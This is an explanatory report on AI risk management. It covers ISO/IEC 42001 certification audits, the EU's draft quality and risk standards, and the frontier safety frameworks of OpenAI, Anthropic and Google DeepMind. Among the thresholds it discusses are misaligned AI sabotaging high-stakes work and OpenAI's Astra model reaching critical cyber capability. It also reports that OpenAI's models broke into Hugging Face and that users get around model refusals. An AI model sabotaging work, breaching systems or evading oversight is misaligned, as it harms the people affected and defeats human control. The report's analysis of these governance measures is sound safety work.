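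Companies often use the two guidance documents to meet parts of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 23894 adds lists of typical AI objectives and sources of risk to the steps in ISO 31000. The maker of the diagnostic model might use it to analyse how an error could lead to a lawsuit, a recall or an injured patient. ISO/IEC 42005 covers when to carry out an impact assessment and how to document it. In that assessment, the company would concentrate on people, asking for example whether the model works less well for some groups of patients and what happens to radiologists' skills once they rely on it.

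### From scoping to surveillance

A company seeking certification first tells the certifier which activities, sites and AI systems its management system covers, and the certifier uses this scope to plan the audit. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules, including rules on auditors' competence, to the general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and check records to see whether they do what the documents describe. For example, the auditors might choose one release of the diagnostic model and follow it from the first risk assessment to the manager's approval.

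The auditors record each unmet requirement as a nonconformity. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the company has to correct it before receiving a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is usually enough. Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision on certification. The certificate lasts three years, during which auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit. The company needs a recertification audit to renew the certificate.

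A certificate is worth more if an accreditation body has approved the certifier. Saxton (2026), in *A blueprint has to choose*, notes that the UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI in January 2026. That was two years after the standard came out. Saxton also warns against treating the standard as a maturity scale. A certificate has no grade, so a company that barely passed holds the same document as one that passed easily.

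At every stage, the auditor examines the process. For the diagnostic model, the auditor checks that the company set a criterion, that competent staff compared the test results with it, and that an authorized person approved the release. The auditor would not normally run the model on a set of scans or decide whether two missed cancers in 10,000 is the right limit.

### A certified company with a dangerous model

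Suppose the company gets its certificate and sells the model to a second hospital, which has older scanners. Over the next year the model misses twelve cancers in every 10,000 scans there, six times the company's limit. Whether the certificate was misleading depends on why the model missed so many.

The company may have followed all its procedures. Its staff identified older scanners as a risk, judged from a small sample that the effect would be slight, and recorded their reasons. The auditor found that qualified people had completed the assessment and correctly reported that it met the standard. In this case the audit worked as designed, but patients were still harmed because the staff misjudged the effect and the auditor had no mandate to repeat their technical analysis.

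The company may also have skipped a test its own plan required. That is a nonconformity, but auditors work from samples and may not see it. If the company has 40 AI systems in scope, one is missing a test, and the auditor checks the files of five, the chance of finding the gap is 12.5%. The chance of finding at least one case rises to about 43% if four systems have the same gap, and to about 98% if half of them do. Audits are therefore more likely to detect widespread failures than isolated ones, though a single lapse can be enough to produce a dangerous model.

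The model may also have been outside the certificate's scope. A certificate for the company's screening products does not cover a new product for emergency departments, but a hospital that sees the certificate on the company's website could easily assume it does.

The company would not necessarily lose its certificate in any of these cases. Clause 10 requires it to deal with the problem, find the cause and prevent a recurrence, and auditors would check that it had done so at their next surveillance audit. The certifier can suspend the certificate if the management system has seriously broken down. A company that discovers the fault, withdraws the model and repairs its testing procedure has arguably shown that its management system works, even if the model has already harmed patients.

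Defenders of certification reply that auditors can verify a company's process but would struggle to test its AI systems themselves. An audit team has only a few days, and most certifiers could not assemble the specialists to test a cancer detector one week and a credit model the next. Test results would also soon be out of date, because the company may update its model every month, whereas a sound testing procedure applies to every later version. A management system also leaves records of who knew what and who approved the release, which helps investigators afterwards.

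The argument about updates is persuasive, and the sampling figures support the claim that audits catch widespread carelessness. But outsiders can also check products. Aviation authorities examine the design of each aircraft type, and European assessors examine the technical files of many medical devices as well as the manufacturer's quality system. Those checks cost more and need specialists. Auditing processes instead is a choice about cost and breadth, and a reasonable one for most office software.

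The case for certifying management systems is weakest for rare and very severe harms. A management system improves by finding errors and correcting their causes, which works well if the errors are frequent and small. A company whose model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack can't wait for an attack to happen before learning that its assessment was wrong. For such risks, what matters most is the quality of the original technical judgement, which ISO/IEC 42001 auditors are least equipped to check.

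### The European quality management standard

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure. The European Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC) to write standards that match specific duties in the Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts these standards. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, but the committee wrote a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, for the Act.

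CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the draft sent out for enquiry, differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in defining quality as meeting regulatory requirements. A company's objectives must serve the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 the company sets objectives that suit its business. The draft is for providers, which the Act defines as those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name.

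Much of the draft's management system matches ISO/IEC 42001. The draft adapts that standard's clauses on leadership, policy and objectives and copies its wording on records of nonconformities, so a certified company already has some of what it needs. The provider still decides which AI systems its quality system covers, but it must take the legal requirements into account, and leaving out a high-risk system would not remove the provider's duties for it.

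The draft goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 on individual systems by requiring a risk management process for each one throughout its life. Test plans must cover the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result. Before testing, the maker of the diagnostic model would have to write down something like "at most two missed cancers in 10,000 scans". "Low tolerance for patient harm" might satisfy NIST's Map 1.5, but it would not meet the draft's requirement.

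Providers must also review planned and unplanned changes to a system, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. They have two days to report incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most others. Consulting people whom the system might affect is only recommended, so an auditor could not fail a supplier solely for building a recruitment tool without speaking to any workers. Comments on the draft may have changed some of these details before publication in July 2026.

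### The European risk management standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, May 2026) is the closest of these documents to a risk assessment framework in the strict sense. It uses the same safety-based definition of risk as ISO/IEC Guide 51 and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It expressly excludes risks to the organisation, such as a fine or a lost contract, which would count under ISO/IEC 42001.

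The provider follows the usual steps, starting from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It must also test the system and apply controls in a fixed order of preference. In product safety, such an order normally puts safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings. So a warning label about older scanners would be a poor substitute for retraining the model on their images.

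After judging each residual risk separately, the provider has to evaluate the overall residual risk. Small risks can add up to an unacceptable one. For example, the diagnostic model might miss 0.8 cancers in 10,000 scans because of older scanners, 0.9 because of dense tissue and 0.6 because of software faults, with no overlap. If the company accepts up to one missed cancer per 10,000 scans from any single cause, all three risks are acceptable separately, but their total of 2.3 exceeds the overall limit of two. The OCC, by contrast, leaves banks free to manage AI's contribution to each type of risk separately.

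The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider still sets those levels, as it would under NIST's framework, but it has less freedom because it must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. This means accepted good practice rather than the latest research. If established cancer detectors miss one case in 10,000, a company would struggle to defend a limit of ten in 10,000.

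Fundamental rights are harder to fit into this scheme. An annex gives guidance on setting acceptability criteria for interference with them, but few people would know how to set an acceptable rate of unlawful discrimination, and some would object to setting one at all. Medical research can inform a limit on missed cancers, but criteria for rights will probably depend largely on legal judgement, which makes results from different providers difficult to compare.

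### Speed, openness and status in late 2026

The European committee has had to work faster than its usual procedure allows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that gets a positive result at the enquiry stage can skip the formal vote, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version. The two bodies called this exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that they also planned a small drafting group to finish the most delayed texts, and that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. The warning has some force, because a standard published with known objections unanswered loses some of its authority.

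EN 18286 seems to have had its vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists formal approval as closing on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. That citation gives a standard its legal effect under the EU AI Act. The Commission checks a standard's content before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*.

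Outsiders still find it hard to see how the committee reaches its decisions. In January 2025 a complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21, according to a European Ombudsman document. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The consumer body ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But a reader of the finished text can't tell whose objections shaped it. In October the Commission proposed changes to European standard-setting in general, which would make the process faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness'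 *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

Most of the set is unfinished. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site, counts 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development, including work on risk management. The draft on logging, the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, went to enquiry in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027. The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, which *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports is a 16-month extension. If the forecast holds, providers will have about six months to apply the logging standard before those duties start.

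Risk management is the more difficult gap, because the draft of EN 18286 requires a risk management system, but the standard it suggests for building one, prEN 18228, could still change. A provider that starts now can use another standard or its own method if it documents the choice and supplies objective evidence that the method meets the law's requirements. A large company with a compliance department can probably manage this, but a small one may prefer to wait for the final text.

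## Company frameworks

The leading AI developers wrote their own risk rules while standards committees were still drafting theirs. The companies' frameworks name a few dangers and set out a response to each, but the company that sets a limit usually also judges whether its model has reached it.

### The if-then design

Most frontier safety frameworks are based on a rule that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. To apply this rule, a company needs a capability threshold, an evaluation that shows whether the model has reached it, the safeguards that the threshold triggers, and a person or body that decides.

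Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can carry out attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance. Experts can then examine doubtful results more closely. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing a model at the High level, and tighter security while developing it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the decision.

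Company frameworks use capability thresholds instead of direct estimates of risk because there is no data on catastrophic attacks that haven't happened yet. Developers can, however, test what a model can do before they release it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI (2025), describes a stricter version of the design. The company sets a risk tolerance, then chooses a measurable proxy for the level of risk and another for how well its safeguards work. If the risk measure reaches its threshold, the safeguard measure must also reach a threshold, and the company must explain why this keeps the residual risk within the tolerance.

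Suppose a company will accept one serious AI-assisted cyberattack in fifty years. If a model completes 60% of a set of hacking exercises, the company requires filters that block 99.9% of malicious requests. It expects 20,000 such requests a year and estimates that one in 1,000 would lead to a serious attack if the model answered it. The filters would let 20 requests through, so the company should expect 20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02 attacks a year, or one in fifty years. If the filters blocked only 99% of requests, it should expect one every five years. Published frameworks rarely include this arithmetic, so readers can't tell how much risk remains after a threshold triggers safeguards.

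The rule also fails without warning if the evaluation underestimates the model. A model that refuses dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, yet a determined user may find a way around the refusals. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, and treats any single round of results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which should warn if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

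### Nine common elements

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to adopt them, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted how many contained each of nine elements.

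| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| **Capability thresholds** | 9 |
| **Security for model weights** | 11 |
| **Safeguards on deployed models** | 12 |
| **Conditions for halting deployment** | 9 |
| **Conditions for halting development** | 8 |
| **Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities** | 7 |
| **Timing and frequency of evaluations** | 9 |
| **Internal or external accountability** | 12 |
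| **A process for updating the policy** | 12 |

The frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds. Among the others, the most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The low count for testing is probably the most worrying, because a company could honestly report that its model was below a threshold when its testers had not tried hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities.

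METR counted only whether an element was present, so a company gets the same credit for a vague intention to involve outsiders as for a detailed procedure. The count of eight for halting development also includes a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

### Anthropic's thresholds, plans and recommendations

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means harms as severe as a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its main table lists four thresholds, each with Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the whole industry.

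| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-novel chemical or biological weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep or improve current protections, including filters on requests and controlled access for trusted users | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
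| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop them | Extend current protections to more uses; warn policymakers about the most worrying threats | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** a widely trusted system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong case that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
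| **Automated research:** AI can do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, monitor all critical AI development and improve internal testing | Make a strong case that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. For novel weapons, for example, it recommends security roughly at level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a US research organisation. At that threshold, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. The table therefore lists what Anthropic thinks would make such a model safe separately from its own, more limited commitments.

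The recommendations call for a "strong argument" where earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls. Anthropic found the lists too rigid for future models. It acknowledges the disadvantage that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The table does not specify which test result would be good enough. The threshold for automated AI research is more definite, since one way to reach it is a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

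A small change in wording can also make it hard to tell whether a threshold has become stricter. In the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In version 3.4, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, so the threshold covers more weapons. But the model must now be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which probably excludes some models that could have helped significantly. Anthropic logged the change in May and said the new threshold better tracks the threat.

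### The roadmap

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy. These goals are not firm commitments. By 1 January 2027, for example, the company wants its internal testers to find more ways around its safeguards than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme do. By the same date it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

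Outsiders can check changes to the roadmap in its log. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted the same staff to work on a broad set of ordinary security improvements. On the same day, having finished a report on data retention, it decided not to set a new goal on the subject and said that other internal processes would keep the work moving. The company's explanations are plausible, and both changes gave it more freedom.

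Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for the ordinary security improvements is 1 July 2027. If that happens, the company could have a model at its highest threshold several months before the improvements are due.

### Risk Reports and external review

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. For each threat, Anthropic presents its evidence about the models, describes its safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

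This sequence is close to ISO 31000's, except that Anthropic's policy sets no maximum risk in advance and has the company weigh risks against benefits in each report. This approach accounts for benefits that a fixed limit would ignore, such as better defences against cyberattacks, but it also lets the acceptable level of risk rise as a model's commercial value grows.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and any decision to develop or deploy that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. But if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already make the world risky, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

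Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a report covers a model at the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can ask for a review at any other time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers see a nearly complete text, as METR did for the August 2026 report, and publish their comments.

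These conditions are good because they address the reviewer's incentives as well as expertise. The timing is weaker because Anthropic can make its decision before the reviewers have finished. It sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier and may later require this.

### Governance at Anthropic

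Anthropic also has a third party check, about once a year, whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Like a certification audit under ISO/IEC 42001, this review covers only procedure.

Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Reports. Under the policy, all staff with regular clearance received them until July, when Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was highly sensitive and its workforce was growing. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, including to someone who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

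Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the same points

The three companies track different sets of dangers. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines "severe" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Google DeepMind covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's table has no row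 for cyberattacks, so a model whose cyberattack abilities reached a critical level at both of the other companies might not reach any threshold at Anthropic.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more than one level of threshold. OpenAI's "High" level covers capabilities that make existing dangers significantly worse, while "Critical" covers unprecedented dangers. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind has long had "critical capability levels" for severe risks, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked capability levels" for significant risks in some areas. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the same update raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

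Google DeepMind's framework leaves the company room for judgement. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. The framework recommends a level of security for each threshold, but the company can accept a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. For misuse risks, the framework requires adequate deployment safeguards only before external release, so further development and internal use can continue without them.

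OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company does not specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because if expert testers defeated one set of filters after ten hours and another after 10,000, OpenAI could call either set sufficient without breaking its own rule.

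The companies also differ in how clearly they identify who decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it, although the board can reverse those decisions. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it, and its section on governance is three sentences long. An outsider could work out from the frameworks who approved a risky release at Anthropic or OpenAI, but not at Google DeepMind.

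A named decision-maker still depends on staff for evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Its framework assigns duties to the advisory group and the leadership, so reorganising the staff who do the testing would not necessarily violate it.

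In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties. The framework covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, and cites ISO 42001 and NIST's framework as influences. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's commitments are now spread across both documents.

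### A model that crossed a threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before the announcement, after several days of tests.

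OpenAI tightened security around its most capable models, restricted their access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold and described the required safeguards. This was the first time the company had placed a model at that level.

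The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company had defined the threshold sixteen months earlier, applied it to a valuable product, and told the public within a day. It acted before it was certain, which is the right way to use a threshold if waiting for proof could be dangerous. The safeguards also required more computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

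It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development. The 2025 framework called for a halt until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The controls it announced on 7 August may count as that specification, in which case work that complied with them could continue. But a list written within hours of the finding may not amount to a standard, and OpenAI should then have stopped all development until it had one. Readers cannot settle the question from the text, because OpenAI both writes the standard and decides whether it has met it.

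OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Constantin reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the pace of the company's work to new safeguards. It cited the Astra result and a separate incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that writes its safeguards after a model reaches the threshold loses much of the benefit of planning ahead.

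### Companies that don't build frontier models

Most companies that use AI will never train a model near these thresholds. Their risks depend mainly on what they use AI for, and a few published frameworks partly reflect this. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains rather than focusing only on catastrophes. NVIDIA sorts risks by a model's capabilities, its intended use and how much it can do by itself. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, includes illegal discrimination and insecure computer code among the harms it considers.

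An internal standard can go further and make use the main criterion. Suppose the maker of the hospital's diagnostic model sorts its AI systems into three tiers:

- **Low:** tools that help staff draft documents. A team leader approves them.
- **Medium:** systems that deal with customers but do not affect treatment, such as the billing chatbot. The head of the product and a security specialist approve them after seeing test results.
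- **High:** systems that influence a diagnosis. A release committee, including a doctor from outside the project, approves each system and every major update. It must see results for each type of scanner and confirm that the model misses at most two cancers in 10,000 scans.

Under this standard, the same language model could be in the low tier when it summarises meetings and in the high tier when it summarises radiology reports. A frontier framework would usually treat both uses the same way, because the model's capabilities are the same. The tiers are much more useful for hospital patients, because a model can miss a tumour even if it is far too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

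A frontier developer can't rely on tiers of this kind because it doesn't know what millions of customers will do with its model, so it is sensible to test for the worst plausible use instead. The tiers can also become outdated as uses change. If employees start pasting scan reports into the drafting tool, it becomes a high-tier system without going through the committee. The company would need to monitor how staff use its tools, or block patient data from those in the low tier.

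### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

The SaferAI study is the most detailed comparison of company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four dimensions. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for not mentioning the subject to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

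| Dimension | Range of scores | Median | Best available practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk identification** | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
| **Risk analysis and evaluation** | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
| **Risk treatment** | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| **Risk governance** | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | 8–34% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework.

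The last column of the table, which shows the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, is more useful than the ranking. At least one company has already put each of these practices in writing, and a company that adopted them all would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from established industries. In risk analysis, the combined best practices score only 39%, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of good methods.

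Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none published estimates of the probability and severity of the risks it had identified. Almost none had a process for finding kinds of risk that were not already on its list. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. METR found accountability measures in all twelve frameworks. Together, the two studies suggest that most companies have acknowledged the need for accountability without working out the details.

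The researchers acknowledge limits in their method. They scored written commitments, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. As an example of a broken commitment, they cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report on test results, although its framework committed it to sharing those results. The scores also reflect whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company could get credit for a clear threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model.

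Scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here because it described threat scenarios in more detail. But AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Scores are low partly because a young field is being compared with industries that have had decades of practice, and I would be surprised if any first-generation framework had scored well.

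Several of the frameworks have changed since the assessment. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, so their scores do not apply to version 3. Version 3 would probably have scored higher on governance because it adds Risk Reports and external reviews, but lower on risk treatment because it drops firm commitments elsewhere, given how the researchers treat discretionary language.

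### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3.0

Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In the policy's changelog, it described the 2024 version as maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 removed this unilateral commitment to pause and separated company plans from industry-wide recommendations.

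Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can bring about the result that all of them would prefer. It argued that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

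The argument depends on how much risk a pause would shift to other companies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer creates a yearly risk of catastrophe of one in 1,000 and a careless rival creates a risk of five in 1,000, for a total of about six. A pause by the careful developer would raise the total if the rival gained enough customers and staff to bring its own risk to seven in 1,000, but would lower it if the rival's risk rose only to 5.5. In general, a pause reduces the total as long as the rival's risk grows by less than the risk the careful developer was creating. Anthropic gives no estimate of these risks in the policy. A pause might also persuade governments to act or other companies to follow, which would strengthen the case for it.

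Critics called the change a broken promise. They have a point, because a commitment to wait for safeguards matters most when waiting is hard, and competition is the main thing that makes it hard. Employees, customers and governments may have relied on the earlier wording. Other developers can also make the same argument, and if each concludes that it can't pause because the others won't, none will pause, even if they all think the risk is too high.

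The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has argued for candour about such constraints. If a company already expects to abandon a promise under pressure, keeping it on paper gives outsiders false reassurance. If companies openly admit that none of them can hold back alone, governments can see where they need to make rules. Version 3 requires some of this candour, since Anthropic must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. But candour reduces the risk only if someone else acts on the information.

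Anthropic kept some conditional commitments. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have good safeguards, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay development until it does. These are sensible ways to escape a collective action problem, but the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. In a close race between secretive companies, neither condition may ever be met. In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances.

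OpenAI and Google DeepMind make allowances for competitors as well. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm the release and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind treats the weak safeguards of similar public models as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI's clause is the tightest of the three because it requires a confirmed event and sets a minimum level of protection. Stelling and colleagues still warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If each company stays only slightly safer than the least careful one, that company's safeguards still determine the level of protection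 for everyone.

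## How laws make voluntary frameworks binding

A company can rewrite or abandon its own safety policy, and until recently the main consequence of doing so was bad publicity. Legislators and regulators have since attached legal consequences to frameworks they did not write, in four ways. They can require a company to publish a framework and follow it, presume that a company following a recognised standard meets its legal duties, offer a defence to companies that follow a named framework, or act against a company whose public promises were misleading. Supervision can have a similar effect, as with the OCC's guidance for bank examiners.

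| Law | Who it covers | What the company must write | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | A framework on ten topics; a report on each new model | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
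| **New York's RAISE Act** | Frontier developers, with the same revenue test for the main duties | A similar framework | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| **EU AI Act: models with systemic risk** | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessments; for those that sign the Code of Practice, a framework and model reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
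| **EU AI Act: high-risk systems** | Mainly providers of systems for uses such as hiring | Technical documents; quality and risk management systems | Often the provider itself, then national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, normally whichever is higher | Main duties for stand-alone systems postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| **Colorado's SB 26-189** | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions about consumers | Notices and records, but no risk management programme | Attorney General | $20,000 per violation | Due to start 1 January 2027 |
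| **US Federal Trade Commission Act** | Most businesses | Nothing | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | In force; inquiries under way |

### A duty to follow one's own framework

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer still chooses most of the commitments in its framework, but the duty to comply makes them binding, and California can fine the developer for breaking them.

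The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

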